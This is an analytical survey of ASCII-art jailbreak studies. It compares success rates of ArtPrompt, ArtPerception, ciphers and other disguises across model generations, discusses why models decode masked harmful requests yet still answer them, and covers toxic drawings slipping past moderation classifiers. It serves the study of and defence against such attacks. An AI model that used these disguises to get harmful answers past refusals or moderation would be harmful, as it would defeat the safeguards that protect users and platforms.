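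Yang and colleagues compared the attacks on four open models from 2024, with the 50 AdvBench instructions and 110 more from another collection, HEx-PHI. GPT-4o was the judge, and again only a 5 counted as success. The table shows averages over the four 2024 models:

| Method | Non-refusal rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ArtPerception | 62% | 29–30% |
| ArtPrompt | 40% | 23% |
| FFA | 15% | 21% |
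| GCG | 26% | 17% |
| DeepInception | 41% | 14% |
| Plain request | 12% | 13% |
| ECLIPSE | 14% | 12% |

FFA exploits a model's errors in logical reasoning, and ECLIPSE uses a language model to search for a string to append. ArtPerception's result is a range because Yang and colleagues ran it twice, choosing the drawing style by exact accuracy in one run (29.2%) and by edit distance in the other (29.7%).

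FFA and plain requests both have higher success rates than non-refusal rates. This is impossible under the definition Yang and colleagues give, because any answer with harmful content counts as not refused. They may have measured refusals in some other way, such as by matching phrases. The success rates are probably more reliable.

ArtPerception's success rate on these 2024 models is about 6.5 percentage points higher than ArtPrompt's, which Yang and colleagues express as a 28% relative improvement. About 70% of the gap comes from one model, Llama-3-8B. ArtPerception sends one harmful message per instruction, while ArtPrompt may send many, so comparing final success rates, if anything, understates ArtPerception's advantage per message.

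ArtPrompt's 23% success rate is well below the 36% and 52% that Jiang and colleagues measured, but the two studies used different models, instructions and judges. Such gaps are common. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the published success rates of attacks in their benchmark. They point to differing definitions of success and to newer models that may be less susceptible.

Mistral-7B, another of the 2024 models, strongly affects the averages. Its answers scored a 5 on 45% of the plain requests and on 44–46% with ArtPerception, so drawing the keyword made almost no difference. The other three 2024 models normally refused, and their averages without Mistral are about 2.5% for plain requests, 17% for ArtPrompt and 24% for ArtPerception.

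FFA did much better than ArtPerception on Mistral, with 60%. Yang and colleagues suggest that this 2024 model may resist harmful words recovered from drawings but be more vulnerable to faulty reasoning. They also note that FFA can make up to 12 attempts. A simpler possibility is that Mistral refused too few requests for a disguise to help, and the drawing mostly made them harder to understand. On two of the other 2024 models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, ArtPerception had the highest success rate, but DeepInception had a higher mean harm score on Gemma-2-9B and FFA had a higher one on Qwen2-7B.

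### Which words to hide, and how many

ArtPerception differs from ArtPrompt in several ways, so its higher average success rate doesn't prove that the recognition test was responsible. Yang and colleagues also tested their attack with a simpler rule for choosing words in place of the second model. On Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, this lowered the success rate from 30% to 16.25%, compared with 11.4% for ArtPrompt. Better word choice therefore seems to account for most of the advantage on this model, and the recognition test and other changes could account for at most about five percentage points.

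The choice of words matters a lot. If the model refuses to discuss roses, even a legible drawing of "winter" achieves nothing. ArtPrompt can recover from a bad choice by trying the other words, but an attacker who sends only one message has to choose correctly the first time.

In the 2024 tests by Jiang and colleagues, hiding two words instead of one raised the average non-refusal rate from 73% to 84% but lowered the average success rate from 36% to 32%. GPT-4 and Claude 2 gave more harmful answers with two hidden words, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to stronger reasoning, while the other three models gave fewer. When an instruction counted as successful if either the one-word or two-word version worked, the average success rate rose to 48%, because each instruction had more tries.

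Yang and colleagues hid between one and four words and found that the best number depended on which 2024 model they attacked. Two was a good compromise for some models, but one seemed to work better for another. Hiding too few words may leave the purpose of the request obvious, while hiding too many gives the model more to decode before it can answer.

Each additional hidden word makes the request harder for the model to recover, partly because the probabilities multiply. If a model works out each hidden word 60% of the time, independently, it gets two words right 36% of the time and four words right 13% of the time. In practice the decline may be steeper, because each hidden word also removes context that helps with the others. For example, "How do I prune a ____ in winter?" is almost certainly about a plant, but "How do I ____ a ____ in ____?" could also be about parking a car in Paris.

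## Why a model may decode a word and still not refuse

Jiang and colleagues attribute ArtPrompt's success to poor recognition, yet they also count on the model to infer the hidden word from the rest of the sentence. This leaves unexplained why a model that has learned to refuse questions about roses would still answer after working out that the missing word is "rose".

### Two chances multiplied

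A masked request succeeds only if the model recovers the word and then answers. As a formula:

success rate = r × a

Let r be the chance that the model recovers the hidden word, and a the chance that it gives a full answer after recovering it. The invented cases below show how better word recovery can raise or lower the attack's success rate. The last row assumes that a model never refuses when it fails to recover the word.

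| | Poor reader | Better reader, same habits | Better reader that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers the word (r) | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Answers once it has the word (a) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Success rate | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Non-refusal rate | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.19 |

To keep success at or below the poor reader's 20%, the better reader has to answer no more than about 22% of the requests it decodes. (For simplicity, the table treats every response to a recovered word as either a full answer or a refusal.)

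The formula is only approximate, because a wrong guess at the word could occasionally still lead to a harmful answer. But since r can't be more than 1, a can't be less than the success rate. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the 2024 model Llama-3-8B gave top-harm answers to 30% of requests with drawn keywords and to about 2% of plain ones. By this formula, it answered at least 30% of the requests it had decoded. Poor reading can't explain that, because a smaller r would mean it answered an even larger share of them.

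### Safety training that covers fewer forms

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed an explanation in *Jailbroken*, before ArtPrompt existed. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. They call the result mismatched generalization, meaning that the model can follow a request in an unusual form but its refusal training doesn't carry over to that form.

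Their main example is Base64, which rewrites data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. They put 32 harmful requests to the models of the time and sorted the responses by hand into on-topic answers, refusals and unclear cases, which included responses from models that had not understood. They also tried ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The last column is calculated from their 2023 results and leaves out the unclear cases:

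| 2023 model and encoding | Answered | Refused | Unclear | Answered, of the clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Base64 | 34% | 66% | 0% | 34% |
| GPT-4, ROT13 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Base64 | 3% | 6% | 91% | 33% |

The last column is a rough estimate of a, because a model can refuse a strange-looking message without decoding it, and the GPT-3.5 figure is based on three requests. Still, the three values are close, while the success rates range from 3% to 34%, so most of the difference in success seems to come from how well each model can read the message. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer against Base64 mainly because it couldn't understand the encoding, and Wei and colleagues warn that larger models may gain such abilities faster than safety training can cover them.

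However, when Wei and colleagues encoded only the request and let the 2023 version of GPT-4 answer in ordinary text, it answered 9% of requests and refused 88%, close to its 94% refusal rate for plain requests. They think that the words a model has already written help trigger a refusal, and that encoding the answer removes this check. ArtPrompt's answers are in ordinary text, so the check should still have worked there, at least in part.

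*Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* offers a more mathematical account, in which an unusual input partly undoes the effect of training. It uses a standard result about reinforcement learning:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × exp(reward / β)

A large β keeps the model close to its behaviour before this training, and a small β lets the reward change that behaviour more. Suppose a model originally answered a question about roses 90% of the time and refused 10% of the time, and that refusing earns 5 more units of reward than answering. The trained model then refuses 94% of the time with β = 1, 58% with β = 2, and 23% with β = 5. The proposal is that jailbreak-style changes to a prompt act as if β had gone up, although nothing in the model has changed.

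The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from an experiment that used harmless questions and didn't measure refusals. Drawing one random word in ASCII art raised the entropy of four models' answers, a measure of how spread out the answers are, by 47.7% on average. Weaker training effects would cause this increase, but so would misreading the word.

A model might also recognise a request as harmful and still answer it. *HARC* (2026) examined the activity patterns associated with harmfulness and refusal in two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In some layers the two patterns were largely separate, so an input could activate one without the other. It hypothesises that certain jailbreaks suppress the refusal pattern whether or not the harmfulness pattern is present. If that is also true of words drawn in ASCII art, teaching a model to read them better wouldn't be enough to make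 it refuse.

### Decoding as a distraction

Perhaps decoding takes up so much of the model's attention that little is left for judging the request. Some evidence suggests that busy prompts reduce refusals even when no word is hidden. *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared short, single-goal prompts with long ones containing several tasks and redundant context. With the long prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.54% to 4.04% on DeepSeek-R1-14B and from 29.23% to 0.58% on the 32-billion-parameter version.

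These are large drops, but besides being harder, the long prompts had more goals and more context than the short ones, and either difference could change how a model treats a request. The paper borrows the idea of overload from psychology, where it means that a person's working memory is full. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be in a language model.

*Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (2026), a study of models that take images, found that degrading the text in an image, for example with noise or by covering part of it, made attacks more successful. The paper attributes this to the effort of deciphering the text, and reports that separating transcription from the safety check restores refusals. That result fits the distraction explanation, but it fits mismatched generalization equally well, because transcription turns the request into ordinary text, which is the form that safety training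 covers best.

*StructBreak* (2026), which presents requests as complex graphs, included a control with irrelevant photographs. The photographs were much less effective, so the mere presence of an image can't explain the effect. The paper concludes that the effort of parsing the graph is responsible. But a complex graph is also a much less familiar way to make a request, so this control doesn't separate effort from unfamiliarity either.

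The two explanations may be compatible. Wei and colleagues tested prompts that place a harmful request among many unrelated ones, and they classify this as mismatched generalization. The 2023 models GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 answered 44% and 47% of these harmful requests, compared with 3% and 0% of plain ones. Safety training might contain few examples of a harmful request among other tasks.

### Guessing the word from the sentence

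Both explanations so far concern a, the chance of an answer once the model has the word. Context mainly affects r. If d is the chance that the model reads the drawing, and g is the chance that it guesses the word when it can't, then

r = d + (1 − d) × g

A model that reads only 3% of drawn words but correctly guesses 60% of the rest recovers about 61% of the words. A drawing the model can't read can still help it guess. In "How do I prune a ____ in winter?", a drawing about four letters wide makes "hedge" less likely than "rose" or "vine".

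Something like this must have happened in the 2024 ArtPrompt tests, unless the drawings were unusually easy. GPT-3.5 gave top-harm answers to 72% of the instructions with a single font, so it presumably recovered the hidden word at least that often. Yet the same version of GPT-3.5 read only 0.10% of the short sequences correctly in the 2024 recognition test. The choice of font could explain part of this gap, because the attack fonts included the two that print ordinary letters inside a frame. Sentence context could also explain part of it, but the published results don't show how much each contributed.

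Newer models show a similar result on harmless questions. In *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, drawing a random word in ASCII art caused no significant loss of accuracy in any of 12 combinations of model and question set. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna, released in 2026. The models may have read the drawn words, guessed them or not needed them, since many words in a multiple-choice question don't affect the answer.

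### A blank in place of the drawing

A blank would test whether the model guesses the word, and other small changes would test the other explanations. Suppose again that a model is supposed to refuse questions about roses:

| Version of the question | Result that would be informative |
|---|---|
| A blank instead of the drawn "rose" | If success hardly changes, the model was mostly guessing |
| A meaningless drawing as wide as "rose" | If this does better than a blank, word length helps |
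| "Rose" in plain letters, plus a drawing of "teapot" to decode | If refusals fall, the decoding task distracts the model |
| "Rose" in a drawn font that the model nearly always reads correctly | If refusals stay low, difficult decoding isn't necessary |

In each case, asking the model separately to identify the missing word would also help. Otherwise, a drop in the attack's success rate could mean either that the model no longer decoded the word or that it started to refuse.

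Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested the blank version. Their attacks also include instructions for decoding the drawing, which may account for some of the effect. Wei and colleagues describe a second weakness, competing objectives, in which training to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse. The teapot version would help test whether the instructions contribute, because it keeps them but leaves the forbidden word visible.

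*PUZZLED* (Ahn and Lee, 2025) tested an attack in which the hidden words are easier to recover. It hid keywords in word puzzles with clues, and it succeeded far more often than ArtPrompt on all five models tested. On GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, it succeeded 96.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for ArtPrompt. So GPT-4.1 didn't generally refuse once it had worked out a hidden request. Either it couldn't recover the drawn words or it was more likely to refuse drawings than puzzles. The comparison is rough because the puzzles hid three to six words per request.

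### Recognition and success on one model

Yang and colleagues tested whether better recognition goes with more successful attacks. They ran eight combinations of font, layout and prompting method five times each on the 2024 model Llama-3-8B, and compared its recognition scores on random strings with the attack results. The table shows the correlations, where 1 is a perfect positive relationship and 0 is none. Edit distance is reversed so that higher values mean better recognition.

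| Attack result | Exact recognition | Edit-distance recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.719 (p = 0.044) | 0.806 (p = 0.016) |
| Mean harm score | 0.804 (p = 0.016) | 0.880 (p = 0.004) |
| Non-refusal rate | 0.423 (p = 0.296) | 0.047 (p = 0.912) |

Taken at face value, this result is what we would expect if r increased while a stayed about the same. The model read more words and gave more harmful answers, but it didn't refuse noticeably more often. If recovering the word had usually led to a refusal, reading more words should have lowered the non-refusal rate, as in the last column of the invented example.

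The result is also evidence against the idea that the model infers the word from context alone. The recognition scores come from random strings, which have no surrounding sentence to help. If the drawings were irrelevant to the attack, we would have little reason to expect those scores to predict its success.

But eight settings are very few. A standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval at about 0.03 to 0.95 for the 0.719 correlation with success, and at about −0.40 to 0.87 for the 0.423 correlation with non-refusal. These intervals overlap too much to establish that recognition matters more for success than for non-refusal. A strict correction for testing the table's six correlations would leave only the 0.880 correlation significant. The settings also differed in prompting method, which could affect both recognition and the attack. Yang and colleagues call the result strong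 support for their approach, which seems too confident for one model and eight data points.

### Teaching GPT-3.5 to read the drawings

Changing a model's reading ability directly is a better test than comparing fonts, and Jiang and colleagues did this in 2024. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 60% of their single-character drawings and tested it on the other 40%. Recognition accuracy rose from 10.26% to 71.54%. They then repeated the single-font ArtPrompt attack:

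| Harm score of the answer (2024) | Original GPT-3.5 | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (extreme harm) | 72% | 64% |
| 4 | 8% | 10% |
| 2 | 6% | 12% |
| 1 or 3 | 14% | 14% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that training on such drawings could mitigate the vulnerability. But the drop from 72% to 64% is only four of the 50 instructions, which could easily be chance. Refusals don't appear to have increased either, since a refusal should normally score 1 and the combined share of 1s and 3s (calculated here from the other rows) didn't change.

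A sevenfold improvement should have made much more difference if poor recognition were the main reason for the attack's success. In terms of the two-factor formula, r probably had little room to rise because GPT-3.5 already recovered most of the hidden words, and nothing in the new training taught the model to refuse requests that contained them. Mismatched generalization therefore explains the 2024 results more convincingly than poor recognition does, though distraction could still have contributed.

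The small effect has other possible explanations. If the split was random, most of the fonts in the recognition test had also appeared in training, so the 71.54% may overstate how well the model would read an unfamiliar font. It also measures recognition of single characters, while the attack used whole words. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, which might have cancelled out some of the benefit from better reading. Fine-tuning a second copy of GPT-3.5 on unrelated data would have shown whether that happened. Training a third copy to refuse ASCII-art requests as well as read them would have tested the mismatch explanation more directly.

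### Decoding and refusal measured separately

Ciphers make it easier to separate the two factors, because each encoded text has one correct decoding and the surrounding words don't give it away. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked five models to decode texts without following any instructions in them. They used 78 harmless texts and 100 harmful instructions for each of nine ciphers and encodings. If a model decodes the harmless texts but fails on the harmful ones, it probably understood the harmful ones well enough to withhold the decoding.

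The table gives the share of texts that three 2024 models decoded exactly, averaged over the four easiest methods:

| 2024 model | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 42% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 19% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decoding accuracy fell by about a third when the hidden text was harmful, while GPT-4o's fell much less. On Morse code, GPT-4o decoded 86% of both harmful and harmless texts exactly. This suggests that Claude's drop was at least partly due to its safety training, and not simply to harmful instructions being harder to decode.

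Partial scores show two different patterns behind the drop. On the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, the 2024 Claude model decoded 64% of harmful instructions exactly and scored 0.65 out of 1 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. The two figures are close, which suggests that it usually either decoded the whole text or declined. On Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, it decoded 58% exactly but scored 0.89 on BLEU, which means many of its failures were nearly complete decodings with small changes. Maskey and colleagues see such changes as another kind of suppression, in which a model avoids reproducing the exact harmful wording. Some could also be ordinary decoding errors, since Claude made a few on harmless Atbash texts.

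This experiment still doesn't measure a, because a model could reasonably decode a harmful instruction and then refuse to obey it. Maskey and colleagues consider a refusal to decode too cautious, and would prefer the model to decode the text and then respond with care.

The same design would work for drawn words, using harmful and harmless words of equal length in the same fonts. The recognition tests by Jiang and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues used only meaningless character sequences, so they can't show whether a model holds back when it reads a harmful word.

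## How success differs between model families and generations

Published success rates for keywords drawn in ASCII art range from 78% on GPT-3.5 in 2024 to zero on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2026. The two figures come from tests that used different requests, fonts and ways of counting attempts, so the drop doesn't measure how much safer models became.

Besides the ArtPrompt and ArtPerception papers, two studies compared ArtPrompt with their own attacks. *Red Queen* (Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models of the time. (This is not the Jiang who introduced ArtPrompt.) *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from late 2025 on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests.

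| Study and attack | Requests | Tries per request | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, 2024: ArtPrompt | 50 from AdvBench | Several fonts, any success counts | GPT-4, top score only | GPT-3.5 78%, Gemini Pro 76%, Claude 2 52%, GPT-4 32%, Llama 2 7B 20% |
| *Red Queen*, 2024: ArtPrompt | 50 from AdvBench | Unclear | Llama 3 70B, any harmful plan or hint | Mixtral 8x22B 48%, Qwen2 7B 48%, GPT-4o mini 38%, GPT-4o 34%, Llama 3 8B 28%, Llama 3.1 70B 22%, Qwen2 72B 22%, Llama 3 70B 20%, Mixtral 8x7B 12%, Llama 3.1 405B 10% |
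| Yang and colleagues, 2025: ArtPrompt | 160 from AdvBench and HEx-PHI | Up to 150 messages | GPT-4o, top score only | Mistral 7B 42.5%, Qwen2 7B 26.9%, Gemma 2 9B 11.9%, Llama 3 8B 11.4% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2025: ArtPerception | The same 160 | One message | GPT-4o, top score only | Mistral 7B 45.6%, Llama 3 8B 30.0%, Qwen2 7B 29.4%, Gemma 2 9B 13.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2025: ArtPerception with settings chosen on Llama 3 | The same 160 | One message | GPT-4o, top score only | DeepSeek-V3 61.3%, GPT-4o 41.3%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 25.0% |
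| Wu and colleagues, 2026: ArtPrompt | 100 from JailbreakBench | Three fonts, probably averaged | GPT-4o, top score only | Gemini 3 Pro 12.67%, Grok 4.1 11.67%, GPT-5.2 0.33%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0% |

Every model in the first four rows dates from 2024 or earlier, as do GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in the fifth row. The four developers in the last row have all since released newer models.

### One model, several results

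In the table, ArtPrompt succeeded against Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, on 28% of requests in one study and 11.4% in another, while ArtPerception reached 30%. Success rates against Qwen2 7B, also from 2024, ranged from 26.9% to 48%. The models were the same each time, so these gaps must come from differences between the tests.

Chance accounts for some of the variation. The 28% figure comes from 14 of 50 requests, so its 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 42%. With 50 requests per model, two models need to differ by nearly 20 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

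The choice of judge probably accounts for more of the difference. Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues had three people label 100 answers to their own attack and compared several judges with those labels. A GPT-4o judge that counted an answer as harmful only if it gave it the highest harm score missed 72% of the harmful answers. They chose a Llama 3 70B judge instead, which was instructed to look for plans or hints and missed 6%. Neither judge flagged a harmless answer. If 30% of a model's answers were harmful, the first judge would report about 8% and the second about 28%.

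This is close to the difference between the two ArtPrompt results for the 2024 model Llama 3 8B. The match could be a coincidence, because Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a different scale and the answers came from a different attack. The GPT-4o judge that had missed 72% was also tested on a second set of 300 examples, where it missed only 10% but wrongly flagged about 22% of the harmless examples.

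### A gap that vanished under another judge

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) shows how a judge can create a difference between model generations. Niloy and Rahaman tested each of seven open models on 250 prompts covering five kinds of attack. The obfuscated prompts use Base64, ciphers, spaced-out letters and similar disguises but no ASCII art, so the results serve here only as a warning about measurement.

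These are the results for three of the models, all from 2024 or earlier:

| Model | No refusal detected by rule | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |

The first column comes from a rule that counted an answer as a success unless it had fewer than 50 characters or contained a phrase from a fixed list of refusals. The rule overstated the success rate for the newer Llama model, Llama 3.1, which looked more than twice as vulnerable as the older one. The phrases on the list had only straight apostrophes, while Llama 3.1's refusals often had curly ones, so at least 49 of its 102 counted successes were actually refusals. Removing them lowers its rate from 40.8% to 21.2%.

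The other two columns come from a language model that judged what each answer contained. The gap between the Llama models shrinks to 1.2 points, which could easily be due to chance, and Mistral replaces Llama 3.1 as the most vulnerable of the seven. If only fully harmful answers count, the older Llama model does slightly worse, with four such answers to the newer model's one.

The second judge may also be wrong. Niloy and Rahaman haven't validated it against human labels, it scored only the first 500 characters of each answer, and a non-expert who did a preliminary check found much lower rates of harm. The apostrophe error is certain, though, and accounts for most of the original gap.

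None of the success rates in the main table depends on a list of refusal phrases, so this mistake can't explain them. Some comparisons still depend heavily on the judge. Wu and colleagues also had Qwen3Guard, a moderation classifier, assess the answers. For ArtPrompt, it gave somewhat higher rates than GPT-4o but in the same order: 19.49% for Gemini 3 Pro, 13.33% for Grok 4.1, 2.69% for GPT-5.2 and 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For CipherChat, an attack that uses ciphers, the rate on Grok 4.1 was 7.67% with GPT-4o as the judge and 49.00% with Qwen3Guard. ArtPrompt therefore worked better than CipherChat on Grok 4.1 when GPT-4o judged the answers, but much worse when Qwen3Guard did.

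### Unequal tries and different drawings

With a single font, the attack succeeded against Claude 2 20% of the time in 2024, slightly less than the 25% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 2025. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2026 was 0%. A higher 2024 figure for Claude 2, 52%, counts a success in any of several fonts, so using it would make the improvement across Anthropic's models look steadier. OpenAI's models show a clearer rise on the single-try basis, from 16% for GPT-4 in the 2024 single-font test to 41% for GPT-4o, another 2024 model, with ArtPerception. The single-try results don't show drawn keywords becoming less effective before 2025.

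Extra tries also help against some models much more than others. In the 2024 ArtPrompt tests, using several fonts instead of one added 32 percentage points on Claude 2 but only 6 on GPT-3.5, which was already at 72%. Luo and Han (2026) found a similar imbalance with plain harmful requests in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, which didn't include ArtPrompt among the 19 attacks it tested. Vicuna, a 2023 model, gave a harmful answer to 58% of requests within five tries and 94% within 36, while Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, went from 5% to 6%. The gap between the two models was therefore 53 points at five tries and 88 points at 36.

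The number of tries per request is harder to work out for the 2026 results. Wu and colleagues' four ArtPrompt success rates are all multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests that each is an average over three rounds of 100 requests, perhaps one round per font. If so, between 13% and 38% of requests would have worked in at least one font on Gemini 3 Pro, between 12% and 35% on Grok 4.1, and at most 1% on GPT-5.2. Even 38% would be half of the 76% that ArtPrompt reached on Gemini Pro in 2024, so its success rate on Google's models has probably fallen.

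The fonts also differed between the studies. ArtPerception's attacks used only the two fonts that print ordinary letters inside a frame, while Wu and colleagues used three others. Framed letters are easy to read, which may also explain why settings chosen on Llama 3 worked better on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 than on Llama 3 itself. All three models date from 2024.

The success rate fell from 25% on Claude Sonnet 3.7 to zero on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and chance can't explain the drop. Differences in judging probably don't explain it either, since both studies used GPT-4o as the judge and counted only the top score as a success. Either the newer model refuses more of these requests or the new drawings are harder to read.

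### Refusing or misreading

In the 2024 single-font tests, ArtPrompt had similar success rates against GPT-4 (16%) and Claude 2 (20%), but it usually failed for different reasons. Claude 2 refused 66% of requests. GPT-4 refused only 22%, and most of the failed attempts against it produced answers that didn't reach the top harm score.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 had little protection against ArtPerception other than refusal. The model failed to refuse 41 of the 160 requests, and 40 of its answers got the top harm score. DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, failed to refuse 136, and 98 of its answers got the top score.

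For the 2026 results, other encodings from the same test offer some clues:

| Attack | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtPrompt (drawn words) | 0% | 0.33% | 12.67% | 11.67% |
| CipherChat (ciphers) | 0% | 0% | 29.67% | 7.67% |
| FlipAttack (reversed text) | 0% | 6.00% | 41.50% | 8.50% |
| CodeChameleon (scrambled text) | 12.33% | 69.33% | 71.00% | 51.67% |

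GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 69% of the scrambled requests but only 0.33% of those with drawn words, so a general tendency to refuse disguised requests can't explain the low rate. Perhaps OpenAI trained it specifically against ASCII art, or it couldn't read the drawings. In Chong's reading test, GPT-5.2 scored at about chance on long drawn strings, while Gemini 3 Flash scored clearly above chance. This fits the explanation that GPT-5.2 couldn't read the drawings, but the strings were much harder than ordinary keywords, and Wu and colleagues attacked a different Gemini model.

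Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for the lowest, with all four disguises. A general tendency to refuse such requests is a more plausible explanation for its results than for GPT-5.2's. The comparison is imperfect because CodeChameleon also presents the request as a programming task, which may itself make a model more likely to comply.

Wu and colleagues also turned reasoning off for every model except Gemini 3 Pro, which they ran at its lowest reasoning setting. This could explain some of Gemini's higher success rate, since reasoning may have helped it decode the request, although Grok 4.1 scored nearly as high without reasoning. The results don't show how more reasoning would affect the rate for any of these models.

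### Size

The ten models in *Red Queen*, all from 2024 or earlier, include five pairs of models, each pair from the same family. The next table compares ArtPrompt's success on each model with the share of plain harmful requests that the model answered. The plain requests come from a separate, larger set.

| Smaller and larger model | ArtPrompt, smaller | ArtPrompt, larger | Plain requests, smaller | Plain requests, larger |
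|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B and 72B | 48% | 22% | 10.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 28% | 20% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and 405B | 22% | 10% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 38% | 34% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B and 8x22B | 12% | 48% | 0.6% | 23.0% |

The larger model did better in four of the five pairs, but only the Qwen2 and Mixtral gaps are too large to attribute to chance, and those two gaps go in opposite directions. In both families, the model that answered more plain requests was also more vulnerable to ArtPrompt. How well a model had learned to refuse therefore seems to matter more than its size. Mistral 7B, the 2024 model that also often answered plain requests, fits this pattern.

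Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues found that larger models were usually more vulnerable to a different attack they developed, which spreads a false story over several messages. They think this is because larger models understand the story better and are better able to write a plan. Models that are better at reading ASCII art could likewise be more vulnerable to drawn keywords.

Niloy and Rahaman found no significant relationship between model size and attack success across their seven models from 2024 or earlier, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters (rank correlation −0.64, p = 0.12). Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the largest is far smaller than current commercial systems.

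### Developers and newer generations

The most direct evidence of improvement comes from tests that run the same attacks on old and new models. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 for resistance to ciphers and other attacks, but has no separate score for words drawn in ASCII art. OpenAI's score rose from 64.85 for GPT-4o (2024) to 96.80 for GPT-5, and Anthropic's rose from 71.55 for Claude 3.5 (2024) to 99.88 for Claude 4.5. Grok's score rose from 73.67 for Grok 3 to 99.72 for Grok 4, then fell to 97.12 for Grok 4.1.

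Open-weight models can also score well. Qwen3.5 scored 99.65 with 27 billion parameters and 99.90 with 122 billion. One developer's scores can change by 20 or 30 points within a generation or two, so a developer's name is a poor guide to a model's score without the version number.

A high score for ciphers doesn't guarantee resistance to every cipher, let alone to words drawn in ASCII art. Gemini 3 scored 96.15 on *aiXamine*, yet CipherChat succeeded on almost 30% of requests to Gemini 3 Pro in Wu and colleagues' test. The best evidence for a real decline in the success of ASCII-art attacks comes from two separate studies of newer OpenAI models. ArtPrompt's success rate had reached 34% on GPT-4o in 2024, but Ahn and Lee measured 1.2% on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and Wu and colleagues measured 0.33% on GPT-5.2.

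Later models also resist other fixed disguises well. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried Base64, character ciphers, split-up requests and role-play on two Anthropic models, with nearly 47,000 attempts on each. The success rate was 0.17% on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Franco did not test ASCII art. ArtPrompt probably would not do much better on these two models, but GPT-5.2's uneven results suggest that resistance to one disguise may not extend to another.

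Newer versions aren't always more robust. Franco ran two other attacks on three Anthropic models: one that searches through many rewritten prompts and one that uses persuasion. Together they succeeded in 2.72% of attempts on Fable 5, 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. The attacks on Fable 5.1 used a different model to write the prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

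The ranking also depends on the judge. Franco counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The scorer used during the search attack would have given success rates of about 16% for Opus 4.8 and about 9% for Fable 5.1, estimated from the share of its successes that the panel confirmed. The panel's rates were 8.5% and 8.8%, which reverses the order.

Better safety training is probably the main reason for the improvement on ciphers, since models from several developers improved on the same test. The cause is less clear for drawn words, because outside researchers can't see whether a developer included ASCII art in its training, and a hosted model may also have filters around it. Luo and Han found success rates near zero in pilot runs on the most advanced proprietary models, which they attribute to extensive internal safety mechanisms. They add that providers can tighten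 filters for accounts with repeated violations. Two research teams could therefore send the same drawing to the same model and get different results, even without any retraining.

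## Toxic messages in ASCII art and text moderation

An insult drawn in ASCII art on a forum is meant for people, and the only model involved is the classifier that checks it first. On many platforms, the classifier lets through messages that seem harmless, and human moderators look at some of the doubtful ones. Suppose a forum bans the word "teapot" and somebody posts it in large letters made of number signs. A moderator could read the word at a glance, but will see the message only if the classifier treats it as doubtful or somebody reports it.

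A model also has fewer clues to an insult drawn in ASCII art than to a masked word in a request, because an insult posted on its own has no surrounding sentence to narrow down the word.

### The ToxASCII results

ToxASCII contains 26 short toxic phrases, each chosen to test a different letter of the alphabet. Berezin and colleagues drew every phrase in 269 fonts, which gives 6,994 drawings. All ten language models in their 2024 tests, including o1-preview and GPT-4o, missed the toxic content every time.

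For comparison, Berezin and colleagues kept the phrases at normal size and swapped some letters for look-alike characters. In 2024 this simpler disguise evaded o1-preview 28% of the time and GPT-4o 41% of the time, but it evaded three of the ten models every time, so ASCII art could not have done better against those three.

Dedicated classifiers did no better in 2024. OpenAI's moderation service, Google's Perspective and the open-source Detoxify found nothing toxic in the drawings.

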